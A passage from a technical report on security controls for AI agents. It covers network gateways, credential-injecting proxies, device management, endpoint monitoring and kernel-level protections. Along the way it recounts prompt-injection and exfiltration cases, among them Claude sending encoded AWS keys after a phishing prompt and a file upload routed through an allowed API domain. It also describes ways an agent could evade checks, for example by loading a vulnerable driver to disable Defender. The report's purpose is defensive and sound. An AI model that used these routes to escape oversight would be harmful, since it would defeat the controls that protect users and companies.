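A gateway on another computer avoids both problems. For agents in the cloud, Anthropic recommends a private network with no direct internet connection, plus a firewall run by the cloud provider that blocks all outgoing traffic except to a proxy. Root access on the agent's machine doesn't include permission to change that firewall. The gateway works only if the machine has no other route to the internet, which is hard to guarantee for a laptop that can join a phone's hotspot.

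A gateway can identify which laptop traffic came from but not which program, so it cannot apply one rule to the agent's commands and another to the user's browser, as a filter on the laptop can. If the gateway allows a file-sharing site because the user needs it, the agent can reach it too. Giving the agent its own virtual machine with its own network address solves this, because all traffic from that address comes from the agent.

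Some traffic may also bypass network limits. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* describes how users can set a session's network access to none, a standard list of domains, their own list or any domain. Even with access set to none, Claude Code can reach Anthropic's API, GitHub traffic uses a separate proxy, and connectors send their traffic through Anthropic's servers. A user who picks "None" therefore still has to check which connectors are on, since a hijacked agent might use one to share a document.

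### Credentials sent after a phishing email

In Anthropic's phishing exercise of February 2026, the employee received the prompt in an email that looked like a colleague's ordinary request for help. One of the prompt's setup steps was to encode a file of AWS keys and send it to an outside address, which Claude did in 24 of 25 runs. Every run used the same prompt, so the result doesn't show how often such phishing would work in general, but it does show that this prompt didn't succeed just by luck.

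The defences inside the model compare the agent's actions with what the user wants, and here the instructions came from the user. Anthropic thinks a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same, and that only the environment could have stopped the theft, by putting the key file out of reach or blocking the transfer.

Claude Code's sandbox can do both, but its default settings would have left the key file readable even if this employee had turned the sandbox on. The sandbox allows no domains at first, so a command that tried to send the keys would have needed approval. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user for that approval, and a person who has just pasted in the prompt as a favour may well give it. The `strictAllowlist` setting is a better defence against this attack because it refuses unlisted destinations without asking.

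The prompt remained a danger after the exercise. Staff shared it for discussion in Slack, the company's chat system, until somebody pointed out that some of Anthropic's own agents read messages there. Anthropic added a distinctive string to the discussion so that it would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

### Files sent through an approved domain

A malicious file got Claude to send a Cowork user's files to an attacker even though an allowlist limited where Cowork could send data. The allowlist included api.anthropic.com because Cowork has to contact Anthropic's API to reach the model. That API also accepts file uploads, and each upload goes to the account whose key is sent with it. The malicious file supplied the attacker's key, Claude used it to upload the files, and the proxy let the request through because its destination was on the allowlist.

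Anthropic now describes each allowlist entry as a "capability grant", because allowing a domain also allows every function that the agent can reach there. Allowing api.anthropic.com, for example, let the agent send files to any Anthropic customer. Anthropic had previously thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations.

The fix was a second proxy, inside Cowork's virtual machine, that inspects traffic to the API. It passes only requests with the session token Cowork issued to that machine, so it rejects requests with an attacker's key. It also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something from elsewhere. Anthropic put the proxy in the virtual machine because its servers can't tell which requests come from Cowork.

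An agent with root in the guest could presumably interfere with a proxy that runs there, and the outer filter would still allow the domain. A gateway outside the guest could run the same token check if it also decrypted the traffic.

Other common entries on allowlists have similar problems. By October 2025, Anthropic had warned that allowing a broad domain such as github.com could let data out, since anyone can have an account there. *Tracekit Box* gives the example of a service that supplies packages for the Go programming language. The service fetches each package from whatever site the package's name specifies, so an agent can use it to pass data to a site that is not on the allowlist. OpenAI's agents got online through a package service in much the same way.

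### How Tracekit Box keeps a token out of the agent's reach

An agent often gets its credentials in a file or an environment variable, where any program it runs can read them. Jin, Guo and Cheung object to this arrangement in *CapSeal* (2026) because the agent can then reveal a key as easily as it can use it. Instead, a program outside the sandbox can add the key to each request.

*Tracekit Box*, an open-source system from Cygnux Labs, does this for agents in micro-VMs. Suppose that the agent needs a GitHub token:

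1. On the host, the operator ties the token to exact site names, such as api.github.com, and to one header, a labelled line at the start of a web request.
2. The micro-VM starts with a random placeholder instead of the token. It has no network card, and its connections can leave only through a proxy on the host.
3. When the agent contacts GitHub, the proxy looks up the address and refuses it if it is private or belongs to the service that gives cloud machines their credentials. A separate program, the signer, then allows or refuses the connection and records the decision.
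4. The proxy opens the encrypted request, replaces the placeholder with the real token in the chosen header and sends the request on.
5. If GitHub's reply repeats the token, the proxy removes it before the agent receives the reply.

If the agent puts the placeholder in any other part of that request, the proxy blocks it. The proxy does not look up the name of an unlisted site until the signer has allowed the connection and a person on the host has approved it. The agent therefore can't use DNS to leak data, and it can't approve its own request because it has no access to the host.

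In a test run on 26 October 2026, Tracekit Box passed all 13 of its end-to-end checks. In one, a test server received the real token while the virtual machine held only the placeholder. In another, the proxy blocked the placeholder when it appeared in the wrong header. Each check was scripted and covered one typical case. Nobody has yet put a capable agent in the system and told it to escape, and the developers have not measured how much the proxy slows requests.

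Testing the software with malformed input revealed nine flaws, which the developers fixed. In the most serious, a malformed request could have sent the real token to another site while the record listed GitHub as the destination. A proxy that holds every key needs this kind of testing because one mistake in it can expose all of them.

### Commercial versions

Several agent sandboxes keep credentials outside the sandbox while letting the agent use them, although *Tracekit Box* states that its author knows of no others besides Tracekit Box. E2B's *Overview* describes a cloud sandbox whose proxy adds stored secrets to outgoing encrypted requests. NVIDIA's OpenShell replaces the key for the AI model on the host, according to NVIDIA's *How do I keep an AI coding agent from leaking my API keys*. Claude Code can show commands a placeholder instead of the real credential if the user turns on an experimental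 setting that lets its proxy decrypt traffic.

The products differ in where the real key may appear. Docker's *Credentials* describes custom secrets, which its proxy inserts wherever the placeholder occurs in traffic to the chosen domain. Infisical, which makes software for storing secrets, offers the same option because some services don't expect the key in a header. Telegram, for example, takes it as part of the web address. Allowing the key anywhere is more flexible than limiting it to a single header, as Tracekit Box does, but also riskier. A hijacked agent could presumably write the placeholder in a public comment on the permitted site, and the proxy would replace it with the real key for anyone to read.

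Default settings matter as much as the design. Deno's cloud sandbox ties each key to named sites but leaves the rest of the network open by default, so the keys are safe but the user's files can be sent anywhere. In Claude Code, a masked credential can be sent to every allowed domain unless it has its own list of sites. OpenClaw, a general-purpose assistant, has a similar proxy that is off by default. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, found that agent software still handles secrets in ad hoc ways.

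Removing secrets from an agent's output is weaker protection than keeping them out of its environment. Cursor's *Secrets & Network* says that Cursor removes "runtime secrets" from its cloud coding agents' transcripts and tool results. The real values are still in the agent's environment, so a script can presumably read one and send it somewhere without printing it. OpenAI's cloud version of Codex deletes configured secrets after setup, before the agent starts, so the agent can't leak them or use them.

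Where the proxy runs also matters. When Infisical's proxy shares a computer with the agent, Infisical relies on an operating system sandbox to keep the agent away from the keys. When the proxy runs on a different host, Infisical relies on the separation between the two machines, which still protects the keys if the agent gains root on its own machine. Companies may also care who runs that host. *Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents keeps agent credentials in your environment* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic now lets companies keep the harness, sandboxes and credentials on their own systems instead of on Anthropic's.

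### What a hidden credential still permits

A placeholder prevents theft of the key, but the agent can still use the key through the proxy. ZenML notes that its own demonstration doesn't limit which requests the agent can send through the proxy to an allowed site. If the hidden GitHub token permits deleting a project, a hijacked agent can delete the project without seeing the token.

The proxy can narrow this by checking requests as well as adding keys. In *Caging the Agents*, the proxy limits the number and size of the agent's requests, which at least slows bulk copying. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a stricter GitHub proxy for cloud sessions. The session holds a limited credential, and the proxy checks both that credential and the operation before attaching the real credential. The agent can upload changes only to the branch it is working on, so an injected instruction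 to overwrite the main version fails.

CapSeal would apply this idea to more services by giving the agent permission for a specific action instead of a key. Jin and colleagues have built a prototype but present only a plan for evaluating it. Such a proxy also has to interpret requests to each service, so somebody must write and maintain rules for every service the agent uses, such as GitHub or the payroll system.

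These designs work better for programs that send API keys than for agents that click. Keeping the browser's session cookie away from the agent would stop it from copying the login, but the agent could still press any button on the page.

### Checks at the remote service

The service can limit what a credential permits. GitHub, for instance, lets a user create a token with an expiry date and selected permissions, and Infisical advises granting only the permissions the agent uses. A token that can only read a project can't delete it, regardless of who holds the token or which machine it is on. A short lifetime gives a thief less time to use the token, although a program can copy a lot of data in an hour.

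A card issuer can enforce a spending limit by refusing payments above a set amount, so a company could give an agent a card with a 200-dollar limit for booking trains. The agent could still buy the wrong ticket, but that purchase would cost no more than 200 dollars. Several small payments can add up, so the limit should cover total spending over a period as well as each purchase.

For larger payments, a bank can require confirmation on the customer's phone. The confirmation message should name the recipient and the amount, because a compromised laptop can display one payment and submit another. The agent also must not have access to the phone. If the bank sends a code by email, or in a text message that the phone copies to the laptop, the agent may be able to read the code and type it in.

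Too many confirmations on a second screen would bring back approval fatigue. Microsoft's engineers use narrow permissions, short-lived credentials and human approval for Azure SRE Agent, which maintains cloud systems. Two of them, Mehta and Agarwal, write in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (2026) that approval is right for irreversible actions with serious consequences. They add that requiring it for every meaningful action leaves a person "operating the system one click at a time".

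Checks that run on a remote service's own servers still hold when an agent or an attacker controls the whole computer. Anyone who controls the laptop's kernel can steal a cookie, forge what appears on the screen and switch off every local filter, but that control doesn't change the bank's records or the permissions that GitHub has stored for a token. If the bank's limit is 200 dollars, it still refuses a request for 5,000.

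However, an agent that controls the laptop can get around these limits if the laptop's login is enough to raise the spending limit, create a broader token or register a new phone. Raising a limit should therefore require something that is not on the laptop, such as approval from the phone or from a second person.

### When the agent and the user share a login

If an agent works in the user's browser, its requests carry the user's cookie, come from the user's network address and have the same format as the user's own, so the service cannot reliably tell them apart. It might notice unusually fast typing or a strange order of clicks, but an agent can slow down, and people who use automation or assistive software can produce similar patterns. The service therefore cannot enforce a rule such as "the agent may not approve invoices" while the agent and the user share a login.

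A separate account or token for the agent removes the ambiguity. The service can then give the agent fewer rights than the user, record its actions separately and revoke its access without logging the user out. Anthropic has not settled whether agents should have their own identities or inherit the user's permissions, and suggests that the answer may be a mixture. Separate identities seem clearly better for consequential actions, but many websites offer each customer only one login, with full rights.

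Even a separate identity doesn't prove what the user wanted. In Hossen's tests, the site could refuse unauthorised approvals only because it had received a list of what the user's task allowed.

### Local damage and permitted requests

An agent can delete a folder or overwrite a contract without sending a packet, and then no check on the network or at a remote service can stop it. If the folder synchronises with an online storage service, the service may delete its copy too, though it may keep earlier versions.

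The other gap is that a permitted request can serve a bad purpose. A payment to a known supplier for a plausible amount passes the allowlist, the token's permissions and the spending limit, even if the invoice is fake. Data-loss prevention software can recognise some sensitive files as they leave, but it can't determine whether the user meant to send them. A successful injection through a legitimate tool is also hard to spot afterwards, because its log entry looks like any other authorised request. Anthropic therefore scans what tools return before the model reads it, even though this adds delay.

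### The expense claim on the network

Suppose the employee's agent runs in a virtual machine behind a gateway that allows connections only to the finance website and the model. If the agent, following the hidden text, tries to send the neighbouring folder to the attacker's site, the gateway blocks the connection, even if the agent has root in the virtual machine. If the hidden text instead includes credentials for the attacker's account with the model's provider, the gateway has to check the session token as well as the domain, because the provider's domain is already allowed.

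The gateway can't stop the agent from attaching the neighbouring files to the claim, because uploads to the finance website are part of the job. The website could give the agent its own account that can create draft claims but not submit them, and the employee could then check the attachments and the total on a phone. If the agent uses the employee's login, the website has to accept anything the employee could have submitted.

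## What company control of devices adds

The owner of a personal laptop sets an agent's limits and can lift them, even when tired or misled by a phishing email. On a work computer, the company can allow only an administrator to set or lift those limits. Companies have long controlled other software this way, and vendors are now extending the same tools to agents.

### Setting rules, enforcing them and watching

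Security products for company computers often combine three jobs that need different privileges and fail in different ways.

A company can set rules for its devices through mobile device management (MDM), which also covers laptops. When the company enrols a computer, a management client built into the operating system connects to a server such as Microsoft's Intune. The client fetches the company's settings and applies them with system privileges, so an ordinary user generally can't change them. MDM can require disk encryption or turn off a feature, but the operating system or the application that receives the setting, not MDM, has to check individual actions.

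Application allowlists limit which programs may run. With App Control for Business on Windows, the kernel checks a program's signature, hash or location before running it. This can stop an employee from installing an unapproved agent, and can stop an approved agent from running a tool it has just downloaded. But the list doesn't restrict what an approved program does, so if Python is on the list, the agent can write a new script and have Python run it.

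Data-loss prevention (DLP) enforces rules about content by looking for confidentiality labels or patterns, such as card numbers, when someone uploads a file, pastes text or copies a document to a USB stick. To intercept these actions, it usually needs a privileged service on the computer, often with a driver or browser extension. It works poorly when the content changes form. Anthropic's phishing exercise used a prompt instructing Claude to encode the cloud keys before sending them, which could hide them from a pattern search. An agent can also put a confidential fact into its own words.

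On phones, some of this enforcement happens inside the AI app. *What's new in Microsoft Intune at Microsoft Ignite* (Microsoft, 2026) lists Claude and ChatGPT among the apps that include Intune's protection code. A company can restrict copying, pasting and saving to personal storage in those apps, even on phones it doesn't manage, but only because the developers added the code.

Endpoint detection and response (EDR) uses a sensor on each computer to record new processes, file changes and network connections. A central service searches the records for signs of an attack. EDR can also stop a process or cut a computer off from the network. On Windows the sensor usually includes a kernel driver, so that it can observe every process and intervene before an operation finishes. Agents make attacks harder to detect, because a coding agent that downloads packages, runs new scripts and reads login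 keys can look much like an intruder.

### Microsoft's controls for agents

Microsoft Agent 365, which launched in May 2026, gives a company a register of its agents. Organisations had registered more than 50 million by November, according to Microsoft's *What's new in Microsoft Agent 365* (2026). It works with Intune and with Entra, Microsoft's service for company accounts and logins. Microsoft announced several additions at its Ignite conference on 17 November, at different stages of completion:

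| Control | What it does | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) | Run an agent's tasks in a sandbox | Generally available since October |
| Agent containment policy in Intune | Sets the most access that such a sandbox may have | Rolling out, first for GitHub Copilot CLI and Codex CLI |
| Software compliance policy in Intune | Marks a computer as non-compliant if it has a banned application | Public preview |
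| Entra Agent ID for other companies' platforms | Gives each connected agent its own identity | Preview, with the rollout due to finish in December |
| Dynamic agent risk | Keeps a running assessment of each agent's risk | Preview |

In *Microsoft Ignite 2026*, Burgerhout (2026) advises administrators to treat the private previews as a sign of future direction and leave them out of rollout plans.

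Under the containment policy, the developer still chooses what a task may access, but the administrator sets an upper limit. Microsoft's *A guide to governing local AI agents with Intune* (2026) explains that the administrator marks folders as denied, read-only or read-write and decides whether the agent gets network access. Windows checks every container that an agent requests against this limit. It refuses any request that exceeds the limit and gives the agent enough information to adjust. For example, an agent might work in a project folder but never get access to a folder of credentials.

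The ceiling applies only to agents that use these containers. In October, Claude Code did not yet support them, but Millward listed it among the agents expected to do so. A company can also ban an agent entirely through the software compliance policy. If Intune finds the banned application, Entra can block the whole computer from protected company resources, even while the agent is idle. The employee regains access by uninstalling the application and passing a new check.

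In the preview, this policy lets administrators ban applications that Windows has registered, but not editor extensions, standalone programs or packages from npm, a service that programmers use to install tools. Command-line agents often come in those forms. ThreatRoundup's *Microsoft Wants to Police the AI Agents on Your Windows PCs* (2026) reports that administrators can find 60 types of local agent, including Claude Code and Codex, so a company may be able to find an agent that it can't select in the compliance policy. An application allowlist could block some of these agents, unless the company also allows the tools that run them.

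### Settings that employees cannot override

Agent makers also let administrators lock some of the agent's own settings. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company does this for its own staff. A configuration file contains defaults, and a separate requirements file contains rules that users can't override. OpenAI's requirements allow Codex to run only in read-only mode or with write access to the workspace, so employees can't turn the sandbox off.

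OpenAI delivers these requirements from the cloud, through macOS's managed preferences or in local files, and they apply to Codex's desktop app, command-line program and editor extension. OpenAI's network rules allow expected sites, block others such as the public text-sharing site pastebin.com, and require approval for unfamiliar ones. Codex must also log in through OpenAI's company workspace so that its activity appears in the company's records.

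Some commands may still run outside the sandbox without approval. One of OpenAI's example rules allows `kubectl get`, which displays information about programs running on a cluster of servers. It changes nothing, but it can display stored passwords if the employee's account has permission to read them. A rule that allows a command because it only reads data can therefore expose secrets, even when nobody can override the rule.

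Cowork has a similar control for files. According to Anthropic, administrators can use MDM to set a list of folders that employees may share with Cowork's virtual machine. This keeps an employee who is tired of refusals from sharing their entire home folder.

These settings protect against a careless or misled user more than against somebody who controls the computer. The requirements file works only if Codex reads and applies it, and nothing requires another agent on the same laptop to do so. A local file also needs protection from editing, which is difficult if the employee or the agent has administrator rights.

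### Distinguishing the agent from the user

If an agent runs under an employee's account and deletes a contract, most logs will attribute the deletion to the employee. An investigator can't easily tell whether the employee deleted it, asked the agent to delete it, or knew nothing about it. The employee may be blamed unfairly, or may blame the agent for something the employee did.

An EDR sensor can sometimes show whether the agent or the employee deleted the file, because it records which process started which. If Codex started a shell and the shell deleted the file, the record links the deletion to Codex. But if Codex clicked "Delete" in the file manager, the record looks much the same as if the employee had clicked it.

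According to OpenAI, ordinary security logs mostly record what happened, and the agent's logs help explain why. Codex can export the user's prompts, approval decisions, tool results and the network proxy's decisions. When OpenAI's endpoint security software reports something suspicious, an AI system reads these logs and helps the security team decide whether it was normal work, a harmless mistake or a real problem.

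Such logs can contain everything the employee typed, including private or confidential material. They also come from the harness, so an attacker who controls it could presumably send false entries. Comparing the logs with EDR records can expose some of these entries, because the attacker would have to falsify both consistently to avoid detection.

Investigators can tell more directly whether an agent or an employee took an action if the agent has a separate identity. When an agent has its own Windows session, Microsoft assigns it a local or Entra identity and attributes everything in the session to that identity. Entra Agent ID similarly gives identities to agents on other platforms, including Amazon's, Google's and Salesforce's. Security staff can then restrict a risky agent without locking out the employee, whereas the software compliance policy can cut off the whole computer.

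Investigators still can't tell from the log whether the employee or a prompt injection caused an action, so they also need the record of the conversation.

### What a virtual machine hides from security software

Isolating an agent in a virtual machine helps protect the computer, but it also hides the agent's activity from the computer's security software. When companies evaluated Cowork, their security teams asked why endpoint detection and response (EDR) software couldn't monitor activity inside it. A sensor on the host detects the virtual machine as a single hypervisor process, so it can't identify which programs are running inside or which of them opened a file.

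Anthropic calls this a risk it missed. It currently lets administrators retrieve Cowork's event logs afterwards, which it acknowledges is not the same as live monitoring. A company can use the logs to investigate a stolen file, but only after the upload has finished. Some companies also have to show auditors that they can monitor every work computer, and an unmonitored virtual machine may put them in breach of their own rules.

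A company could install a second sensor in the guest if the product allows it. That sensor would observe the agent's processes, but an agent with root in the guest could try to disable it. The host can still observe changes to shared folders and the guest's network connections without trusting anything in the guest, though in less detail. Monitoring from the host may be enough for a virtual machine that holds only a few receipts. A company that gives an agent a desktop of business applications has more reason to monitor the guest as well.

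### Suspending an operation for review

Ordinary EDR has detailed records of the computer's activity but usually doesn't know what the user asked the agent to do. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSentinel*, combine the two and review sensitive operations before they go ahead. Their system for Linux works as follows:

1. A small addition to the agent tells a separate monitoring program which process to watch. Before each use of a tool, it also sends the monitor the conversation so far.
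2. Sixteen probes in the operating system trace events such as starting a program, opening or deleting a file, and connecting to a server.
3. When the agent or a program it started attempts a sensitive operation, AgentSentinel suspends that process. Fixed rules decide the simple cases, and earlier decisions settle some of the rest.
4. For the remaining cases, a language model receives a summary of the task, the operation and the chain of processes that led to it. If the model considers the operation safe, the process continues. Otherwise, AgentSentinel ends the process and alerts the agent.

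The agent can start the tracing but has no command to stop it.

The researchers built a benchmark of 60 attack scenarios. In some, a web server or a PDF contained malicious instructions. In others, the attacker hid a back door in an ordinary program such as `ls`, which lists files. In others still, the agent was asked to damage its own supporting software. Without AgentSentinel, the attacks succeeded in an average of 87 per cent of scenarios across four models.

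AgentSentinel defended successfully in 79.6 per cent of scenarios on average. The rate was 96.7 per cent when Claude 3.7 Sonnet served as both agent and reviewer, but only 61.7 per cent with GPT-4-Turbo. The success rate includes some runs in which AgentSentinel blocked a harmless operation but the agent still finished its task. All four models tested are old, so these rates are a poor guide to current products.

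The study's comparison of reviews with and without system tracing is more useful today. When the same models reviewed only the conversation and tool requests, the average success rate fell to 29.2 per cent. For example, one agent used an unfamiliar tool to display the first line of a file. The command looked harmless, and only the trace showed that the tool was a script that ran each of its arguments, including the file, as a program.

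Tracing can also help AgentSentinel check clicks. If the browser starts immediately after a click, AgentSentinel can check whether opening a browser fits the task. Tracing would presumably reveal less about a click on "Submit" in a browser that is already open, because the resulting encrypted connection may look like any other.

Most of the wrongful blocks involved installing software. With GPT-4o, AgentSentinel blocked an agent from installing a PDF tool and then from building it from source, so the agent gave up. Wrongful blocks affected 10.8 per cent of scenarios on average, and missed attacks affected 4.2 per cent.

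AgentSentinel missed some attacks because it suspended only the first four generations of processes, so a malicious operation in the fifth went ahead. It also stops suspending a process once reviews of its operations have taken 110 seconds in total, so that the agent's tools don't time out. An attacker could presumably use up that time with harmless operations first. Hu and colleagues tried five kinds of attack on AgentSentinel itself, each against all four models, and 17 of the 20 attempts failed. None of the attempts involved using up the 110 seconds.

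In the efficiency test, AgentSentinel suspended 4,990 operations. Rules or earlier decisions settled 70 per cent of them, and the model reviewed the rest, about 2.8 for each use of a tool. The researchers couldn't measure the delay reliably because network speeds varied. The agents ran in containers, which share the host's kernel, so probes on the host could monitor the processes inside. The same probes would not be able to monitor processes inside a virtual machine.

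### The price of security software in the kernel

A sensor in the kernel can observe and stop much of what happens on a computer, but a mistake in it can crash the whole machine. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its EDR software for Windows. The update made the kernel driver try to read a 21st input value when the software had supplied only 20, so the driver read memory outside the input list and crashed Windows.

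CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had affected 8.5 million computers. Many computers crashed again each time they restarted because the driver loaded early during start-up. Staff often had to visit each machine and delete the faulty file by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations.

Microsoft has since required the security vendors in its partner programme to test updates more thoroughly and release them gradually. It has also added a recovery feature that lets a computer download a fix when it can't start. In July 2025 it began a private preview of a system that lets security products run outside the kernel, where they can crash without taking down Windows. The preview didn't require vendors to give up their kernel drivers.

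Gradual releases have a drawback too, because the computers updated last stay exposed for longer. That risk may be growing as AI finds more flaws. Microsoft's monthly update for November 2026 fixed more than 1,000 vulnerabilities, compared with fewer than 100 in March, according to ThreatRoundup.

Moving a sensor out of the kernel also makes it easier to attack, unless the operating system protects it. Microsoft Defender's tamper protection stops even a local administrator from turning off important protections through the usual settings and commands. Windows also runs Defender's main service as a protected process, which ordinary programs can't stop or alter even with administrator rights.

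An agent with administrator rights can still get around this by installing a legitimate driver with a known flaw, using the flaw to run code in the kernel, and stopping Defender from there. Microsoft blocks many such drivers, but its list can't include flaws that nobody has reported. Microsoft also doesn't consider the separation between administrator and kernel a security boundary. Tamper protection can therefore stop an agent that tries the obvious command to turn Defender off, and it can slow down a skilled attacker, but withholding administrator rights from the agent protects the sensor better.

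### Treating a model as an insider

On 1 May 2026, six government agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint advice on agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) tells organisations to work out what could go wrong and to keep monitoring agents. It also suggests considering other solutions for repetitive tasks, including dropping processes of little value. For example, a company might be able to abolish a form instead of giving an agent permission to fill it in.

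A summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*, adds that organisations should start with lower-risk tasks. The risks listed by the trade publication TechNation include obscure event records and "privilege creep", in which an agent collects permissions over time and nobody removes the old ones. In separate advice from July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommends monitoring throughout a task, which may include live observation, alerts, logs and a way to halt the agent. Cowork's log export alone would not provide live observation.

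In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (Nadella, 2026), Microsoft's chief executive takes a similar position. He argues that companies should treat a model like a powerful employee, because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or fall under someone else's control. This holds even if the model has no bad intentions. The argument leads to familiar measures such as a separate identity, limited privileges and logs. Nadella also wants an authorised person to be able to stop a model mid-task.

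Nadella insists that the controls must sit outside the model, which is close to Anderson's requirement that a program be unable to tamper with its own monitor. He accepts that models may test each other, but warns that using one opaque model to watch another produces "nested black boxes". He therefore wants tamper-proof records that people can read, and he doesn't want any single model to control both an action and the evidence about it.

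Microsoft's plans partly depend on using models to check other models. *Microsoft on securing the agentic insider*, a company blog post from October 2026, proposes "guardian agents" that supervise every action before it happens and respond as an agent's risk rises. Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft unveils tools to monitor and corral rogue AI agents*, reports that the new tools can block an agent from making changes, require a person to step in or shut the agent down. These responses can be fixed in advance and work reliably, but a model that assesses the risk incorrectly may not trigger them. AgentSentinel has the same weakness, as its results with GPT-4-Turbo illustrate.

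The comparison with employees is useful for deciding on access, but it has limits. The prospect of dismissal or prosecution deters many people, but a company can't count on either to deter a model. An agent can also copy thousands of files before anyone reads an alert, so reviewing logs the next morning protects less against an agent than against most employees. However, a company can record an agent's work far more closely than it could decently record a person's, and can suspend the agent without a disciplinary hearing. Microsoft sells many of the tools Nadella argues for, but his argument rests on principles much older than those products.

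### The expense claim on a company laptop

A company that manages the employee's laptop can approve one agent and limit it through Intune. If the agent runs in a container, the administrator can deny it access to folders that hold credentials or payroll records. But the administrator sets these limits for the agent, not for each expense claim, and doesn't know where every employee keeps receipts. The policy will therefore probably allow a broad area such as Documents, which may also include the neighbouring folder.

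If the agent follows the hidden text and tries to upload that folder, DLP may stop the files that have a confidentiality label or contain a recognisable pattern, but it may miss an unlabelled letter. EDR may register only a browser sending files to a website, which happens many times a day. If the upload succeeds, the agent's logs can help the security team trace it to the poisoned receipt and warn other employees who received the same PDF.

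## Which limits hold when the agent controls the operating system

An agent can gain control of an operating system because a user gave it administrator rights for a task, or because it exploited a flaw. It can then switch off much of the computer's security software, and features such as Defender's tamper protection only make this harder. The usual argument about what still holds has three steps:

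1. A limit holds only if the party it limits cannot rewrite it.
2. An agent with root rights or control of the kernel can rewrite whatever that operating system enforces.
3. The check therefore has to sit outside that operating system.

The conclusion is right, but only with a careful definition of "outside".

### When the agent could rewrite a limit but doesn't

A limit can hold even if the agent is able to rewrite it, and many do because the agent doesn't try to remove them. For example, a rule in a settings file that the agent can edit still stops an ordinary mistake. But such a limit depends on the model's behaviour, which a prompt injection can change, so it may fail during an attack, when the user needs it.

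A rule holds only if the agent can't change it, and even then the agent may find a route that the rule doesn't cover. For example, Gemini CLI used the shell to write a file that its file tool had refused to write.

Some limits don't depend on a rule. Root access doesn't help the agent read the salary letters if nobody has copied them to the computer, or if the computer holds only encrypted copies and the key is elsewhere.

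### Protecting a program from its own kernel

How much an administrator can change depends on the operating system. In its published criteria for deciding which Windows flaws to fix with a security update, Microsoft says it intends to defend the boundaries between ordinary programs and the kernel, and between users, login sessions and virtual machines. But it counts administrators as part of Windows' trusted computing base, because they can disable security features and uninstall security updates. Android is stricter, since its SELinux policy restricts even system programs that run as root.

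Some computers protect a few things from their own kernel, so some limits hold even when an agent controls it. According to Apple's *Operating system integrity*, the memory controller in Apple's chips blocks any change to the kernel's code after start-up. On newer devices, a monitor with more privilege than the kernel also protects the tables that determine which memory each program can use. Apple designed it to work even when an attacker can write to the kernel's memory. On iPhones, these protections also ensure that only signed and trusted code runs, but Macs lack that rule because Apple designed macOS to run any code. On both, the kernel still controls which documents a program may open, so the monitor can't replace file permissions.

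Windows can protect some login secrets in a similar way. Its Credential Guard feature keeps them in an isolated process, whose memory the hypervisor hides from the rest of the operating system. An agent that controls the kernel can't read them, but Microsoft warns that malware on the computer can still use the privileges that go with a credential. Developers can put other secrets, such as encryption keys, in enclaves, which are isolated regions within a program. An enclave can protect a key even from a malicious administrator. But Microsoft's *Everything Old Is New Again* points out that this creates a new boundary between the enclave and the program around it, so the enclave's developer has to treat data from the program as untrusted.

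These protections can themselves be flawed. cert.dk's *CVE-2024-21302 (GCVE-0-2024-21302)* (2024) records a flaw in Windows' hypervisor-based security that let an administrator replace current system files with outdated versions. Microsoft completed its fixes in July 2025.

*Overshadow* (Chen, Subrahmanyam and colleagues, 2008) describes a hypervisor meant to protect the data of whole applications from a compromised operating system. The application uses its memory normally, but if the operating system tries to read a page of that memory, the hypervisor encrypts it first. The operating system can therefore move the page to disk and back without learning what it contains. The hypervisor also keeps a fingerprint of the page to detect changes.

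Ports and Garfinkel, in *Towards Application Security on Untrusted Operating Systems*, examined what a hostile kernel could still do to such an application. A program relies on the kernel to find the right file, report the time and deliver messages. If the kernel returns false results, even a correct program may expose its secrets. The kernel can also stop the program from running.

Ports and Garfinkel propose checking the results the kernel returns where possible, because checking them takes much less code than providing the service. Overshadow needed fewer than 20,000 lines to protect an application's memory, files and control flow, while an operating system has millions. The screen and keyboard are harder to protect. The kernel can record a password as the user types it, display a fake window or supply false input. Ports and Garfinkel suggest giving the application its own trusted display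 program, but the user then has to trust all of that program's code.

Once a computer-use agent controls the kernel, an approval dialog on the same screen can't establish that a person approved the agent's request, because the agent can generate the approving click itself.

In each of these designs, something with more privilege than the kernel controls the protected part. The check can therefore be on the same laptop, as long as the kernel has no authority over it. The agent must also be unable to change the check's settings from inside the operating system, for example with a login that can raise a spending cap.

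### What survives at each grade of control

The following tables apply this reasoning to the limits that each of the five layers enforces, the credentials it stores and the logs it keeps. A credential survives if the agent can't copy it, even if the agent can still use it. A log survives if the agent can't alter or delete existing entries.

On the host:

| Layer | Agent has the user's session | Agent has administrator or root rights | Agent controls the kernel |
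|---|---|---|---|
| Agent program | Nothing survives. The agent can start another program without the limits, and the stored login and log are usually the user's own files | Nothing survives, because an administrator can open and change other accounts' files | Nothing survives, because the kernel can read and change the program's memory |
| Browser | Company policies survive, because users can't edit them. Saved logins and history don't, because the browser opens them under the user's account | Nothing survives, because an administrator can edit the policies and open the files | Nothing survives, because the kernel can read and change the browser's memory |
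| Operating system | All three survive if they belong to the system or another account, because the kernel refuses access. The user's own don't | Limits and logs mostly don't survive, because the kernel allows nearly all an administrator's requests. Credentials survive only if a more privileged layer hides them | Limits and logs don't survive, because the kernel enforces and stores them. Credentials survive only if a more privileged layer hides them |
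| Hypervisor | Nothing survives for the user's own virtual machines, because the user can change their settings and open their files. Other accounts' machines are safe | Limits and logs don't survive, because an administrator can reconfigure the machines and delete files. Credentials survive if the hypervisor hides them from the host | The result is the same if the hypervisor runs beneath the kernel. If it is part of the kernel, as KVM is on Linux, nothing survives |
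| Network gateway and remote service | All three survive, because the agent has no administrative rights on those machines | All three survive, because the laptop's administrator has no special rights there | All three survive, because the laptop's kernel doesn't control those machines |

In a guest:

| Layer | Agent has a user's session | Agent has root rights | Agent controls the guest's kernel |
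|---|---|---|---|
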